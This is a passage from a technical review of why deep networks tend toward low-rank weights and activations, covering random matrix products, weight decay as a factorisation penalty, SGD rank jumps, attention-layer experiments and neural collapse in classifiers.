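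Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 sets of random weights for networks with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, each 32 neurons wide. They passed 256 random inputs through every network and computed the effective rank of the Gram matrix between inputs. They tested linear and ReLU networks, with normally and uniformly distributed weights. In all four cases, deeper networks tended to have lower effective ranks, and the distributions for different depths overlapped only a little. In the linear networks, the extra layers add no new functions and only change how often random weights produce each one.

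A 2 × 2 example shows why. A 2 × 2 matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and its singular values are the ellipse's half-lengths along its two axes. Suppose every layer stretches one direction by 2 and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged. If two such layers stretch the same direction, their product has singular values 4 and 1. If they stretch perpendicular directions, both singular values are 2. If the directions are 45 degrees apart, the singular values are 3.32 and 1.20, a ratio of 2.8, compared with 2 for a single layer. The ratio exceeds 2 at every angle below 62 degrees, so with random angles a second layer usually makes the ellipse longer and thinner.

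This continues with more layers. Once the ellipse is very thin, a new layer multiplies its length by between 1 and 2, depending on the angle, with a typical factor (the geometric mean over all angles) of 1.5. The layer always doubles the area, so the thickness typically grows by only 2/1.5 = 1.33. The ratio of length to thickness therefore typically grows by a factor of 1.5/1.33 = 1.125 per layer. For a layer that stretches by a and b, this factor is ((a + b)/2)²/(ab), which is 1 if a = b and greater than 1 otherwise.

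Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, derive the growth rates for Gaussian matrices of any size. For 2 × 2 matrices, their formula implies that the ratio of the singular values doubles with each layer in the long run. They also prove that the singular values separate in a simple model of ReLU that switches off random neurons in each layer.

Huh and colleagues prove a theorem for infinitely wide linear networks with square Gaussian weight matrices: the effective rank of the product falls as the number of layers grows. At infinite width the effective rank itself would be infinite, so they replace the list of singular values with a probability density. The resulting entropy measures what fraction of the width is in use. Random matrix theory supplies the exact density for a product of L matrices, and the proof shows that the derivative of the entropy with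 respect to L is negative. Evaluating the entropy shows how large the effect is:

| Layers | Effective rank of the product, as a share of the width |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 16 | 19% |

At a width of 32, the last row corresponds to about six dimensions. Huh and colleagues found that the singular values of finite matrices, at widths of 32 and 256, closely followed the theory. *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products* (2020) gives a rule for wide, deep networks that holds whether width or depth grows faster. It implies that the middle singular value shrinks relative to the largest by a factor of about √2 per layer, or about 256 over 16 layers.

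### Exceptions among random networks

Weight space is infinite, so a "share" of it only makes sense relative to a probability distribution over the weights, and the result depends on which distribution is chosen. For example, an orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally, so a product of orthogonal matrices has full effective rank at any depth. Orthogonal starting weights are a practical alternative to Gaussian ones, and the choice between them affects training, as described below.

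The effect of depth also depends on the activation function and the size of the weights. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) describes two regimes for very deep tanh networks. In one, the activations for different inputs become perfectly correlated, so the scaled Gram matrix approaches a matrix of ones, which has an effective rank of 1. In the other, called chaotic, the correlations approach zero and the Gram matrix approaches the identity, which has the highest possible effective rank. Depth therefore raises the effective rank in the chaotic regime.

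ReLU networks do not appear to have a chaotic regime, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that people do not typically train networks with the settings that produce it. The exception therefore limits the conjecture more in principle than in practice. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found a similar dependence on the activation function, though it measured the complexity of a random network's output rather than the rank. The output of random ReLU networks stayed simple at every depth, but with some other activation functions, greater depth and larger weights made it much more complex.

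Residual connections are a more important exception, because nearly all large networks now use them. They add a layer's input to its output, which replaces the weight matrix W with W + I, where I is the identity matrix. If W is small, W + I stretches every direction by nearly the same amount. With stretches of 1.1 and 0.9, the ratio in the ellipse example grows by about 1 per cent per layer, instead of 12.5 per cent.

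In an appendix, Huh and colleagues trained linear networks of up to about 30 layers on a low-rank regression problem. Effective rank kept falling with depth in networks without residual connections, but levelled off after 8 layers in networks with them, whether or not the network also used batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch of examples. They suggest that residual connections preserve rank either by passing the input on unchanged or by giving the signal a shorter route through the network. Either way, the theorem for plain products is of little use for predicting how rank changes with depth in a modern residual network.

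### After training

To see whether the pattern holds after training, Huh and colleagues trained their random ReLU networks by gradient descent until they had zero training error. The targets came from a matrix of known rank, called the task rank. Training moved the networks' effective rank towards the task rank, but deeper networks still ended with a lower effective rank. Networks with 4 or 8 layers did best on held-out data. Effective rank also fell with depth in trained networks with other activation functions, including tanh, GELU and sine.

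Next they varied the training method. They trained linear networks with 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers using:

- gradient descent, with and without Nesterov momentum
- Adam
- L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss
- CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that uses no gradients
- random search, which drew 100,000 networks and kept the best

Deeper networks ended at lower effective rank with every method. But the first four methods all use gradients, and random search was the only one that did not reach zero training loss. The random search result mostly reflects the rank of random networks, which the earlier experiment had already established. So the only evidence that solutions fitting the data have low rank without gradient descent comes from CMA-ES, in small linear networks.

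Another test checked whether deep networks end at low rank only because they start there. It used linear networks 32 neurons wide, with a task rank of 24. In one set of runs, networks of every depth started from the weight distribution of a 32-layer product, so even the shallow ones began at low rank. The shallow networks rose to a higher rank, while the deep ones stayed low. Huh and colleagues conclude that depth matters more than the starting rank.

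The growth equation for deep linear networks also predicts this result, so the result does not favour the volume argument over the theory of gradient descent. Later work found that the starting weights do matter. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studied a simplified 16-class classifier in which the embeddings are free variables. After long training, the effective rank of its average outputs was 15 with one layer and about 4 with many, but larger starting weights led to a higher final rank.

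The two explanations may describe successive stages of one process, in which random initialization spreads the singular values apart and gradient descent then amplifies the largest ones. The growth equation assumes that the layers start out balanced, but ordinary random weights are not exactly balanced. Haas and colleagues show that widely separated singular values can replace this assumption, because they align the main singular vectors of partial products with those of the whole product. Under strong assumptions about how the singular values scale with depth, the growth equation then holds up to a factor for each singular value.

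They tested this in a ten-layer network trained on handwritten digits. The alignment extended over more layers after training than before, and the singular values split into two clusters. But the pattern of active neurons was fixed, whereas in a real ReLU network it differs between inputs and changes during training. The theorems about random weights also do not prove that the separation persists during training.

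### Failure to fit the data

In several of these experiments, the deepest networks did not fit their training data. Huh and colleagues show this most clearly with ReLU networks of width 64, trained on 128 examples from linear tasks of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted every task, but in deeper networks the loss rose with both depth and task rank. Low-rank bias would explain the higher loss, but so would poor optimisation, in which case the low final rank would only be a sign that training had stalled.

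They responded by searching for better settings. For the ReLU networks, they tried ten learning rates, several scales for the starting weights and five random starts, and trained for 24,000 passes through the data. For a deep linear network with a task rank of 24, they varied the learning rate, momentum and learning-rate schedule. With the best learning rate, the loss fell to 0.08 after about 3,000 passes and stayed there until pass 10,000. They acknowledge that another optimiser might succeed.

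This rules out a badly chosen learning rate, but not a failure of optimisation. A deep linear network of full width can represent any target matrix, so if the loss stays above zero, training has failed to find a solution that exists. *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) shows that this can happen when a linear network has Gaussian starting weights and its width grows more slowly than its depth. Gradient descent then usually stays near the loss of a network that outputs zero, and remains there for a number of steps exponential in a power of the depth. Each layer's gradient is multiplied by products of the other layers' weight matrices, which shrink it almost to zero.

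Gradient descent converges quickly from orthogonal starting weights, and the width it needs does not depend on the depth. The search that Huh and colleagues describe varied the scale of Gaussian weights but did not include orthogonal weights. Other starting points also avoid the exponential delay. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019) proves this for sufficiently wide layers, and *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves it for layers that start approximately balanced.

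The proof for orthogonal weights is also a counterexample to the idea that depth alone produces low-rank activations. Hu and colleagues show that throughout training, the singular values of every partial product stay within 10 per cent of their common starting value. The hidden layers therefore preserve every dimension of the input, even though the complete product comes to fit the target. The result holds at any depth, provided the layers are wide enough for the data and the target.

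The best evidence for the conjecture comes from the runs in which networks of every depth reached zero training error, because depth lowered the rank of the trained networks even though training succeeded. However, we can't tell from these runs whether the cause is the number of low-rank solutions or the way gradient descent searches among solutions.

### Choosing at random among solutions

The most direct test of the volume argument, called guess and check, uses no optimiser. It draws random weights and keeps them only if the network fits the training data. Repeating this gives a random sample of the solutions.

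In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) show that the volume argument is correct for one case of the matrix-sensing problem described earlier. They analyse guess and check for a linear network with d layers and a true matrix of rank 1, and prove that a randomly chosen solution also predicts the missing measurements well, except with a probability of order 1/d. The proof uses the separation of singular values, which makes a long random product almost always close to a rank-1 matrix. Under their assumptions about the measurements, a near-rank-1 matrix that fits them must be close to the true one.

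However, the theorem assumes a true matrix of rank 1 and rescales the random weights so that their product has norm 1. If the true matrix had rank 24, depth would make it harder to find any solution, because most deep random products would be too close to rank 1 to fit the measurements.

Alexander and colleagues also prove that width has the opposite effect in linear and tanh networks. If the depth stays fixed while the hidden layers become wider, guess and check eventually does no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. In the limit, the entries of the product become independent random numbers, so the known measurements give no information about the missing ones. Gradient descent provably succeeds in a two-layer linear version of the same problem, so the volume argument cannot explain its success there.

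The growth rates from Haas and colleagues explain the difference. For five-dimensional inputs and hidden layers five neurons wide, the ratio between the largest and smallest stretch grows almost fourfold per layer. With hidden layers 1,000 neurons wide, it grows by about 0.2 per cent per layer, because each layer combines so many random weights that it stretches all five directions almost equally. After 100 layers the ratio would be about 1.2. The 32-neuron networks in the original experiments were a favourable case for the conjecture, because the random inputs spanned all 32 dimensions.

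Experiments on images have compared the accuracy of random and trained solutions, but not their rank. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) used guess and check to find networks that could tell two handwritten digits apart from 16 examples. These networks averaged about 83 per cent accuracy on new images, while networks trained from properly scaled weights reached 96 per cent. Adding layers made random solutions less accurate, and made trained networks worse or left them unchanged. Greater width improved only the trained networks. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the effect of depth to the architecture and the benefit of width to SGD. Huh and colleagues also attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, but in these experiments the effect was harmful.

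*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found a less consistent effect of depth. The study examined networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, using a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have a given training and test accuracy. Adding a convolutional layer improved the typical solution in three of six comparisons and worsened it in the other three. More data generally brought random solutions closer to trained ones. For the basic network on handwritten digits, gradient descent's advantage fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 training examples to 13.5 with 600.

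*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) found that networks sampled from high-entropy regions, which take up a large volume of weight space, had higher effective rank in their attention and MLP layers. This conflicts with the idea that low rank is typical of the largest regions. It does not refute the conjecture about depth, because testing that would require comparing networks with different numbers of layers.

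### Extra linear layers in image classifiers

Making a nonlinear network deeper usually widens the range of functions it can express. To add depth without changing that range, Huh and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with a product of several matrices, with no nonlinearity between them, so the expanded network can express exactly the same functions as the original. For convolutional layers, they added convolutions that mix the channels at each image position separately.

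They first tested this on a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, using the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 sets of small photographs:

| Matrices per original layer | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 61.2% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 | 88.0% | 61.5% |

The expanded CIFAR-100 network had a lower-rank Gram matrix and overfitted less. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the gains shrank as the original network got deeper. Doubling each layer raised AlexNet, with 8 layers, from 57.3 to 59.1 per cent, ResNet10 from 62.8 to 63.7, and ResNet18 from 67.3 to 67.7. From ResNet34 on there was no benefit. (The paper's text reports a loss of accuracy, while the table caption mentions only the lack of a noticeable improvement.)

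Huh and colleagues interpret the pattern as a useful bias that has become too strong. Their regression experiments support this, since deeper linear networks generalised better when the task rank was 4 and worse when it was 30. But the ResNets also have residual connections, so the ResNet experiment does not isolate the effect of their original depth.

It is also uncertain whether low rank caused the gains. On CIFAR-100, directly penalising the effective rank raised accuracy by only 0.2 points and penalising the nuclear norm raised it by 1.1, while using two matrices per layer raised it by 4.2. If lower rank were the main benefit, the direct penalties should have raised accuracy more. Huh and colleagues suggest that the extra layers combine the effects of depth and gradient descent, which a penalty on the final matrix cannot reproduce. But extra layers also change the speed of training, and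 weight decay acts differently on several matrices than on their product. The ImageNet runs used weight decay, and Huh and colleagues found that retuning it was important for larger models.

Neither explanation neatly fits how rank changes during training. In both the original and the expanded CIFAR-100 networks, the effective rank of the weights fell early in training and then slowly rose again. In greedy low-rank learning, which starts from very small weights, rank mainly increases. Weights of ordinary size already use many directions at the start, so the first strong components could lower the effective rank by outgrowing the random background, and weaker components could raise it later. The volume argument covers only where training is likely to end, so it cannot explain why the rank falls and then rises.

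## The view that weight decay is the cause

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. In a network with several layers, this indirectly penalises rank, because a low-rank function usually needs smaller weights than a high-rank function of similar size. On this view, low rank is a property of the solutions with low penalised loss, regardless of which optimiser finds them.

### The cheapest way to factor a matrix

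Weight decay does not bias a single weight matrix towards low rank. It penalises the sum of squared entries, which equals the sum of squared singular values, so it shrinks every singular value in the same proportion. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) point out in *Spectral Weight Decay* that this does not favour removing the small ones.

Now suppose a deep linear network has to compute a matrix A as a product of L factors. In the simplest case, A is a single number, s = w₁w₂⋯w_L. The average of the squares wⱼ² is at least their geometric mean, s^(2/L), and equals it only when all the factors have the same size, so the smallest possible sum of squares is L·s^(2/L). For example, 2 × 2 × 2 and 8 × 1 × 1 both equal 8, but the squares of the factors sum to 12 in the first case and 66 in the second.

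For matrices, Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, use the fact that decay balances the factors. Let the penalty be λ times the sum of squared weights, and let G again be the negative gradient of the data loss with respect to the product. Write Pⱼ for the product of the factors after the jth and Qⱼ for the product of those before it. Where training comes to rest, the pull of the data on each factor cancels the pull of decay:

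2λWⱼ = PⱼᵀGQⱼᵀ

Multiplying on the right by Wⱼᵀ gives 2λWⱼWⱼᵀ = PⱼᵀGQⱼ₊₁ᵀ. Multiplying the same condition for the next factor on the left by Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ gives 2λWⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = PⱼᵀGQⱼ₊₁ᵀ. The right-hand sides are identical, so WⱼWⱼᵀ = Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁. This is the balance condition that the theory of gradient flow had to assume at the start of training. The same algebra holds if we fix the product at A and minimise the weights, with a Lagrange multiplier in place of G.

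In a balanced product, every factor has the singular values s₁^(1/L), s₂^(1/L), …, where s₁, s₂, … are those of A. Squaring them and adding up over all L factors gives the lowest cost:

cost(A) = L · (s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …)

Here are the costs for two matrices with the same Frobenius norm:

| Factors L | Singular values 1 and 1 | Singular values 1.41 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
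| 10 | 20 | 10.7 |

As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every positive s and stays at 0 for s = 0, so the penalty approaches L times the rank. With few factors, the penalty still depends on the size of the singular values. A rank-1 matrix with singular value 3 has a penalty of 6 at L = 2, more than the first matrix in the table, but only 12.5 at L = 10.

At L = 2, the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce a given matrix is twice its nuclear norm. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, work out the effect on a two-layer linear network whose inputs vary equally in all directions. If the loss is half the squared error and the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of squared weights, the network learns s − λ for each singular value s of the target, or zero if s is below λ. The earlier target had singular values 4, 2 and 1, which gradient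 flow alone eventually learns in full. With λ = 1.5, the network instead learns 2.5, 0.5 and 0. A single matrix under the same penalty learns s/(1 + λ), which gives 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so it keeps rank 3.

### One-way jumps in rank

With three or more factors, the penalised loss can have several local minima of different rank. The growth equation for singular values shows why. The data make a singular value σ of the product grow at the rate Lσ^(2−2/L) times their pull p, while decay shrinks it at the rate 2λLσ. Growth wins only if

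p · σ^(1−2/L) > 2λ

With two factors, the condition does not depend on σ. With a pull of 1 and λ = 0.1, σ grows only if it is above 0.008 with three factors, or above 0.04 with four. A singular value that falls below this threshold keeps shrinking, even if the data could sustain a larger value.

Gradient noise can push singular values below the threshold. Wang and Jacot prove this for matrix completion when each step of SGD uses one known entry drawn at random. If every draw over a long stretch comes from the same r columns of the matrix, the weights that serve only the other columns receive no gradient, and decay shrinks them almost to zero. The product then has rank of about r. For a small enough learning rate, SGD reaches a region of such low-rank weights from any starting point with probability 1 and never leaves it. Decay also sustains the noise, because without it SGD stops once it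 fits every known entry and the gradient from each entry is zero.

The theorem gives little information about how long a jump takes. For a matrix whose smaller dimension is d, it guarantees a jump within T steps with probability at least (r/d)^T, where T is roughly 1/(λη) and η is the learning rate. With d = 2, r = 1, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, T is about 50 and this lower bound is about 10⁻¹⁵. The proof also requires learning rates far smaller than 0.2 and assumes sampling with replacement, whereas most training uses each example once per pass. Because the theorem holds for r = 1, SGD eventually drops to rank 1 even if the true matrix has higher rank, so training has to stop before the rank falls too low.

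In experiments, jumps came much sooner. Wang and Jacot used a 2 × 2 matrix with top row (1, x) and bottom row (0.25, 1), which has rank 1 only if the missing entry x is 4. A three-factor network with the settings above jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. They also copied the network at various times and trained the copies with weak decay and a low learning rate. Copies made before the jump ended at rank 2 with the wrong x, while those made after it ended with the right one. When they replaced 0.25 with 0.1, none of five three-factor networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-factor networks did. The high-noise phases combined strong decay with a high learning rate, so the runs don't separate the effects of the two.

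### Rank for nonlinear functions

To extend the cost to nonlinear networks, *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) defines two kinds of rank for the functions that ReLU and similar networks compute. The Jacobian rank is the highest rank, over all inputs, of the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can reduce its input to k numbers and compute the output from those alone. It is at least the Jacobian rank and can be higher. In one of Jacot's examples, the function maps the plane onto two crossing lines. Around almost every input, the output moves along only one line, so the Jacobian rank is 1. The bottleneck rank is 2 because no single continuous coordinate can describe every position on the two lines.

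Jacot proves that as the number of layers L grows, the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can compute a given function, divided by L, ends up between the function's Jacobian rank and its bottleneck rank. The upper bound comes from constructing a network in which a few early layers reduce the input to k numbers, the middle layers copy those numbers, and a few late layers compute the output from them. Copying takes k weights of size 1 per layer, so the squared weights of a very deep network sum to about kL. The lower bound comes from the factorisation cost, because the Jacobian at any input is a product of the weight matrices with some neurons switched off.

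At finite depth, this leads to the awkward prediction that the global minimum of a deep enough network is close to rank 1, whatever the rank of the function that generated the data. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set by projecting the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide and bending the line through all the required outputs. Its representation cost is at most L + C_N, where C_N depends on the training data. If the true function has rank k, its representation cost is at most kL + C, so the rank-1 function has the lower cost once the network is deep enough. If C_N were 1,000, C were 40 and k were 4, this would happen beyond 320 layers. With more data the line has to bend more sharply, so C_N rises while C stays the same. Jacot therefore expects a range of intermediate depths, wider for larger data sets, in which the global minimum has the true rank.

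An experiment by Jacot fits this. Jacot used weight decay to train a network with 13 layers of 100 neurons on 500 examples from a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs, and the activations in the middle layers were approximately rank 4. This is direct evidence about activations, whereas the minimal-norm theorem of Timor and colleagues is about weight matrices. But Jacot never saw gradient descent underestimate the true rank, even in very deep networks. Training probably settles in a local minimum, so the theory of global minima doesn't predict what very deep networks learn.

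### A bound from forgotten updates

Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, connect decay to rank without using the factorisation cost. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column of error signals times a row of activations, so it has rank 1. The gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Each step also multiplies the existing weights by 1 − 2μλ, where μ is the learning rate. After n steps, the weight matrix is the sum of two parts:

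- the matrix from n steps earlier, multiplied by (1 − 2μλ)^n
- n recent updates, with a combined rank of at most nB

Choosing n large enough to make the old part negligible gives the bound. If the norm of the weights settles down, then late in training the matrix, scaled to norm 1, lies within ε of a matrix with rank at most

mB · ln(2/ε) / (2μλ)

Here m is 1 for a fully connected layer and the number of image patches for a convolutional one. The bound requires no assumptions about the data and does not grow with the width of the network. It predicts lower rank with stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches.

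The numerical limit is rarely useful, though. Galanti and colleagues illustrate it with a network 10,000 neurons wide, a batch size of 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. The limit is about 7,100 for ε = 0.3 and about 11,200, more than the width, for ε = 0.1. Increasing the batch size to 128 and reducing λ to 0.0005 would raise it to about 3.8 million. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to Adam, whose rescaling can turn a low-rank gradient into a full-rank update.

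### Clustered activations and low-rank weights

A more recent theorem, from *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, 2024), bounds the rank using the structure of the data instead of the batch size. It also relies on the fact that when training with weight decay reaches a stationary point, each weight matrix is proportional to the gradient of the data loss. If some layer produces only K distinct activations, and inputs with the same activation share a label, the gradient for any later layer is a sum of K rank-1 matrices, so that layer's weight matrix has rank at most K.

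If the activations only cluster around K points, the result holds approximately:

distance of W from the nearest matrix of rank K or less ≤ M · V / λ

V is the mean squared distance of the activations and labels from their cluster centres. The distance is squared because the first-order errors within each cluster cancel. M measures how sharply the gradient for W curves as the activations and labels vary. The theorem applies to nonlinear networks of any depth, but it requires a point where the full gradient is exactly zero and a smoothness condition that ReLU does not satisfy. Because M depends on the trained weights, the formula does not guarantee that doubling λ halves the distance.

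The theorem assumes the clustering. A second theorem shows that complete clustering by class has the lowest weight penalty in every hidden layer, but only under much stronger assumptions. The network must fit the data exactly, its first hidden layer must be as wide as the number of training examples, and the penalty must leave out the first layer's weights. The activation functions after the first layer must be invertible. Zangrando and colleagues also limit the singular values of the activations and exclude solutions whose rank is below the number of classes, so the theorem does not establish that such solutions have a higher penalty. They also prove that if all layers are equally wide, a path along which the penalty falls leads from almost every exact fit to a fully clustered one. They do not prove that gradient descent follows this path.

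One test of the first theorem used four-layer networks trained on ten random clusters of points, with varying cluster spread and decay strength. All the weight matrices had a rank of essentially 10 when the clusters were tight, whatever decay strength was tested. For wider clusters, stronger decay brought the ranks closer to 10. In ten-layer tanh networks trained on 200 handwritten digits, the ranks were close to 10 from all 100 random starting points. Those runs also penalised the activations directly, so they do not isolate the effect of weight decay.

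### Experiments that vary weight decay

Most experiments measure the rank of weights, which can overstate decay's effect on activations. Once training with decay has converged, each row of a weight matrix is a linear combination of the layer's input activations, so the matrix cannot have a higher rank than those activations. Without decay, the random initial weights remain in directions that the activations don't use, and can keep the matrix at full rank. Removing decay can therefore raise the rank of the weights without changing the activations.

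This affects the experiments by Galanti and colleagues, who trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed one setting at a time. Stronger decay lowered the average rank of the weight matrices, and they saw the same in fully connected networks and a small vision transformer. Without decay, batch size barely affected rank. They conclude that decay is necessary for the low-rank bias. But they measured rank by scaling each matrix by its norm and counting the singular values above 0.001, and leftover random weights can easily produce singular values above that threshold.

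Effective rank is less sensitive to such remnants. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports experiments from 2024 on an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model. In all four, the effective rank of the weights fell during training, and it fell further with weight decay. Yunis also reports results for small networks that show grokking, where performance on new examples improves suddenly long after the network has fitted its training data. Without enough decay, neither the improvement nor low-rank weights appeared. The singular vectors of neighbouring layers lined up only weakly. The factorisation cost relies on such alignment, so it describes these networks approximately at best.

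One component of a transformer, the attention head, matches the two-factor theory. It compares word positions using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, with no nonlinearity between them. A second product, of the value and projection matrices, determines what the head passes on. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that, for any differentiable loss, adding weight decay on two such factors gives the same local minima as adding a nuclear norm penalty on their product, within the rank that the factors allow. The difference between the two penalties also shrinks exponentially to zero under gradient flow with bounded weights, so the pressure towards low rank begins well before training converges.

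They then varied decay only in the attention layers of language models with 125 million parameters. Stronger decay reduced the rank of both products, and the common setting of 0.1 reduced it noticeably compared with no decay. Performance changed little. With decay fixed at 0.1 in the other layers, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.72 with no attention decay, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25.

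Larger models gave a different result at the usual decay of 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters and found that the query-key and value-projection products were both close to full rank at that setting. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product close to full rank. In Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product barely changed up to a decay of 1.0, then collapsed at higher values along with performance. The decay at which the OLMo-2 model best predicted held-out text fell with longer training, from 0.6 at 20 training tokens per parameter to 0.1, the lowest value tested, at 140. The attention matrices of the fully trained public OLMo-2 model are also nearly full rank.

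Andriianov and colleagues show that a penalty aimed at rank can reduce it much further than ordinary weight decay does. Their version of decay subtracts a constant from each singular value instead of shrinking all of them in proportion. Singular values of 1 and 0.1 might become 0.95 and 0.05, where ordinary decay would give 0.95 and 0.095. In a Llama-type model with 257 million parameters, this cut the mean effective rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, while validation loss rose by 1.10 per cent. They also compressed models with 500 million parameters by replacing the weight matrices with low-rank ones. If they allowed loss to rise by 4 per cent, they could shrink a model trained with their method by a factor of 1.89, but one trained with ordinary decay by a factor of only 1.14.

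Even when adjusting weight decay changes the rank, the factorisation penalty may not be the reason. Many networks normalise a layer's output, so doubling the layer's weights does not change the function. In these networks, decay does not directly limit the function, but it keeps the weights small, so each training step changes their direction more. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) draws on earlier work that describes this as a change in the effective learning rate. A higher learning rate can itself lower the rank, as Chen and colleagues found in their work on gradient noise.

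### Low rank without weight decay

The main objection to this view is that low rank also appears without weight decay. Gradient descent found low-rank solutions to matrix completion without it, and the ReLU networks in which Matveev and colleagues found most of the extra parameters nearly free were also trained without it.

Classifiers are weaker evidence for the objection because their usual loss, cross-entropy, has a similar effect to decay. Over long training, it favours small weights for a given margin between the classes, as does the logistic loss discussed earlier. Jacot trained classifiers of two depths on points in a plane and found that adding decay hardly changed the class boundaries, while changing the depth clearly did. Matrix completion uses squared error, so cross-entropy does not explain its low rank, which depends instead on small starting weights.

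Weight decay makes training less dependent on small starting weights because it removes what remains of them. It can also eliminate weak components that the data support, as in the example with singular values 4, 2 and 1. How much it removes depends on how long training lasts. With the update rule of Galanti and colleagues, a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, an unused weight takes about 46,000 steps to shrink to 1 per cent of its starting value. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, that is about 118 passes through the data.

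Language models may not train for long enough for weight decay to remove unused weights. At each step, AdamW, the version of Adam that most of them use, multiplies each weight by one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, an unused weight would still have 55 per cent of its starting value after 20,000 steps. With a decay of 1.0, it would have 0.25 per cent. This could explain why the query-key products in Han and colleagues' models lost rank only under strong decay. It does not explain why the value-projection products stayed near full rank even at 1.0, perhaps because the models kept using those directions to fit the data.

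## The view that classifiers collapse each class onto its mean

For classifiers, a more specific prediction than low rank is that late in training, the embeddings use one dimension fewer than there are classes, however wide the layer is. A network that sorts images into ten classes and has 512 dimensions in its last hidden layer would use nine of them.

The prediction goes back to experiments by Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They kept training networks that already classified nearly all their training examples correctly. The cross-entropy loss is still positive at that point and falls as the network grows more confident, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights. The experiments covered 480 networks from three families of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven data sets, from MNIST's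 handwritten digits to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Training lasted 300 to 350 passes through the data, always with weight decay. The embeddings of each class drew together, and the class means spread out into a regular arrangement. Both changes continued well after training accuracy reached 99.9 per cent (99.6 per cent on ImageNet).

### The four properties

Let h be the embedding of a training example from class c, μ_c the mean embedding of that class, and μ_G the mean over all C classes. If every class has equally many examples, the covariance of the embeddings is the sum of two matrices:

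Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all examples

Σ_B = average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over all classes

Σ_W describes the variation within classes, and Σ_B the variation between them. Write m_c = μ_c − μ_G for the centred class means, M for the matrix with these means as its columns, and W for the output weights, with one row w_c per class. Neural collapse then consists of four properties:

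- Variation within classes vanishes: Σ_W → 0.
- The centred means form a simplex frame: their lengths become equal, and the cosine between every pair approaches −1/(C − 1).
- The output weights align with the means: W/‖W‖ − Mᵀ/‖M‖ → 0, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm.
- The network chooses the nearest mean: the class with the largest output w_c·h + b_c is the class with the smallest distance ‖h − μ_c‖.

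The cosine follows from the centring. If C unit vectors have the same cosine q between every pair, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q. Centred means add up to zero, so q = −1/(C − 1). A squared length cannot be negative, so q cannot be smaller than this, and the angle is the largest that C vectors can all have with one another. The angle is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.06 degrees for 1,000.

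With three classes, the centred means could be

m₁ = (1, 0), m₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), m₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

These vectors have length 1, add up to zero and point 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. Suppose the output weights equal these means, and a new input has the embedding (0.2, 0.9), measured from the overall mean. The three outputs are 0.20, 0.68 and −0.88, so the network predicts class 2. The squared distances to the means are 1.45, 0.49 and 3.61, so the class 2 mean is also the nearest. The largest output and the nearest mean always give the same class here because ‖h − m_c‖² = ‖h‖² + 1 − 2m_c·h, and only the last term differs between classes.

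These three means lie in a plane, however many neurons the layer has. With C classes, each centred mean is minus the sum of the others, so the means span at most C − 1 dimensions. A simplex frame spans all C − 1 with equal singular values, so its effective rank is C − 1. In a layer of 512 neurons with ten outputs, collapse would leave 503 dimensions unused. Each unused dimension frees one direction per output, for a total of 5,030 of the 5,130 directions in the output weights and biases. But the output layer holds only a small part of most networks' weights, so collapse would free many more weights if it also reached earlier layers.

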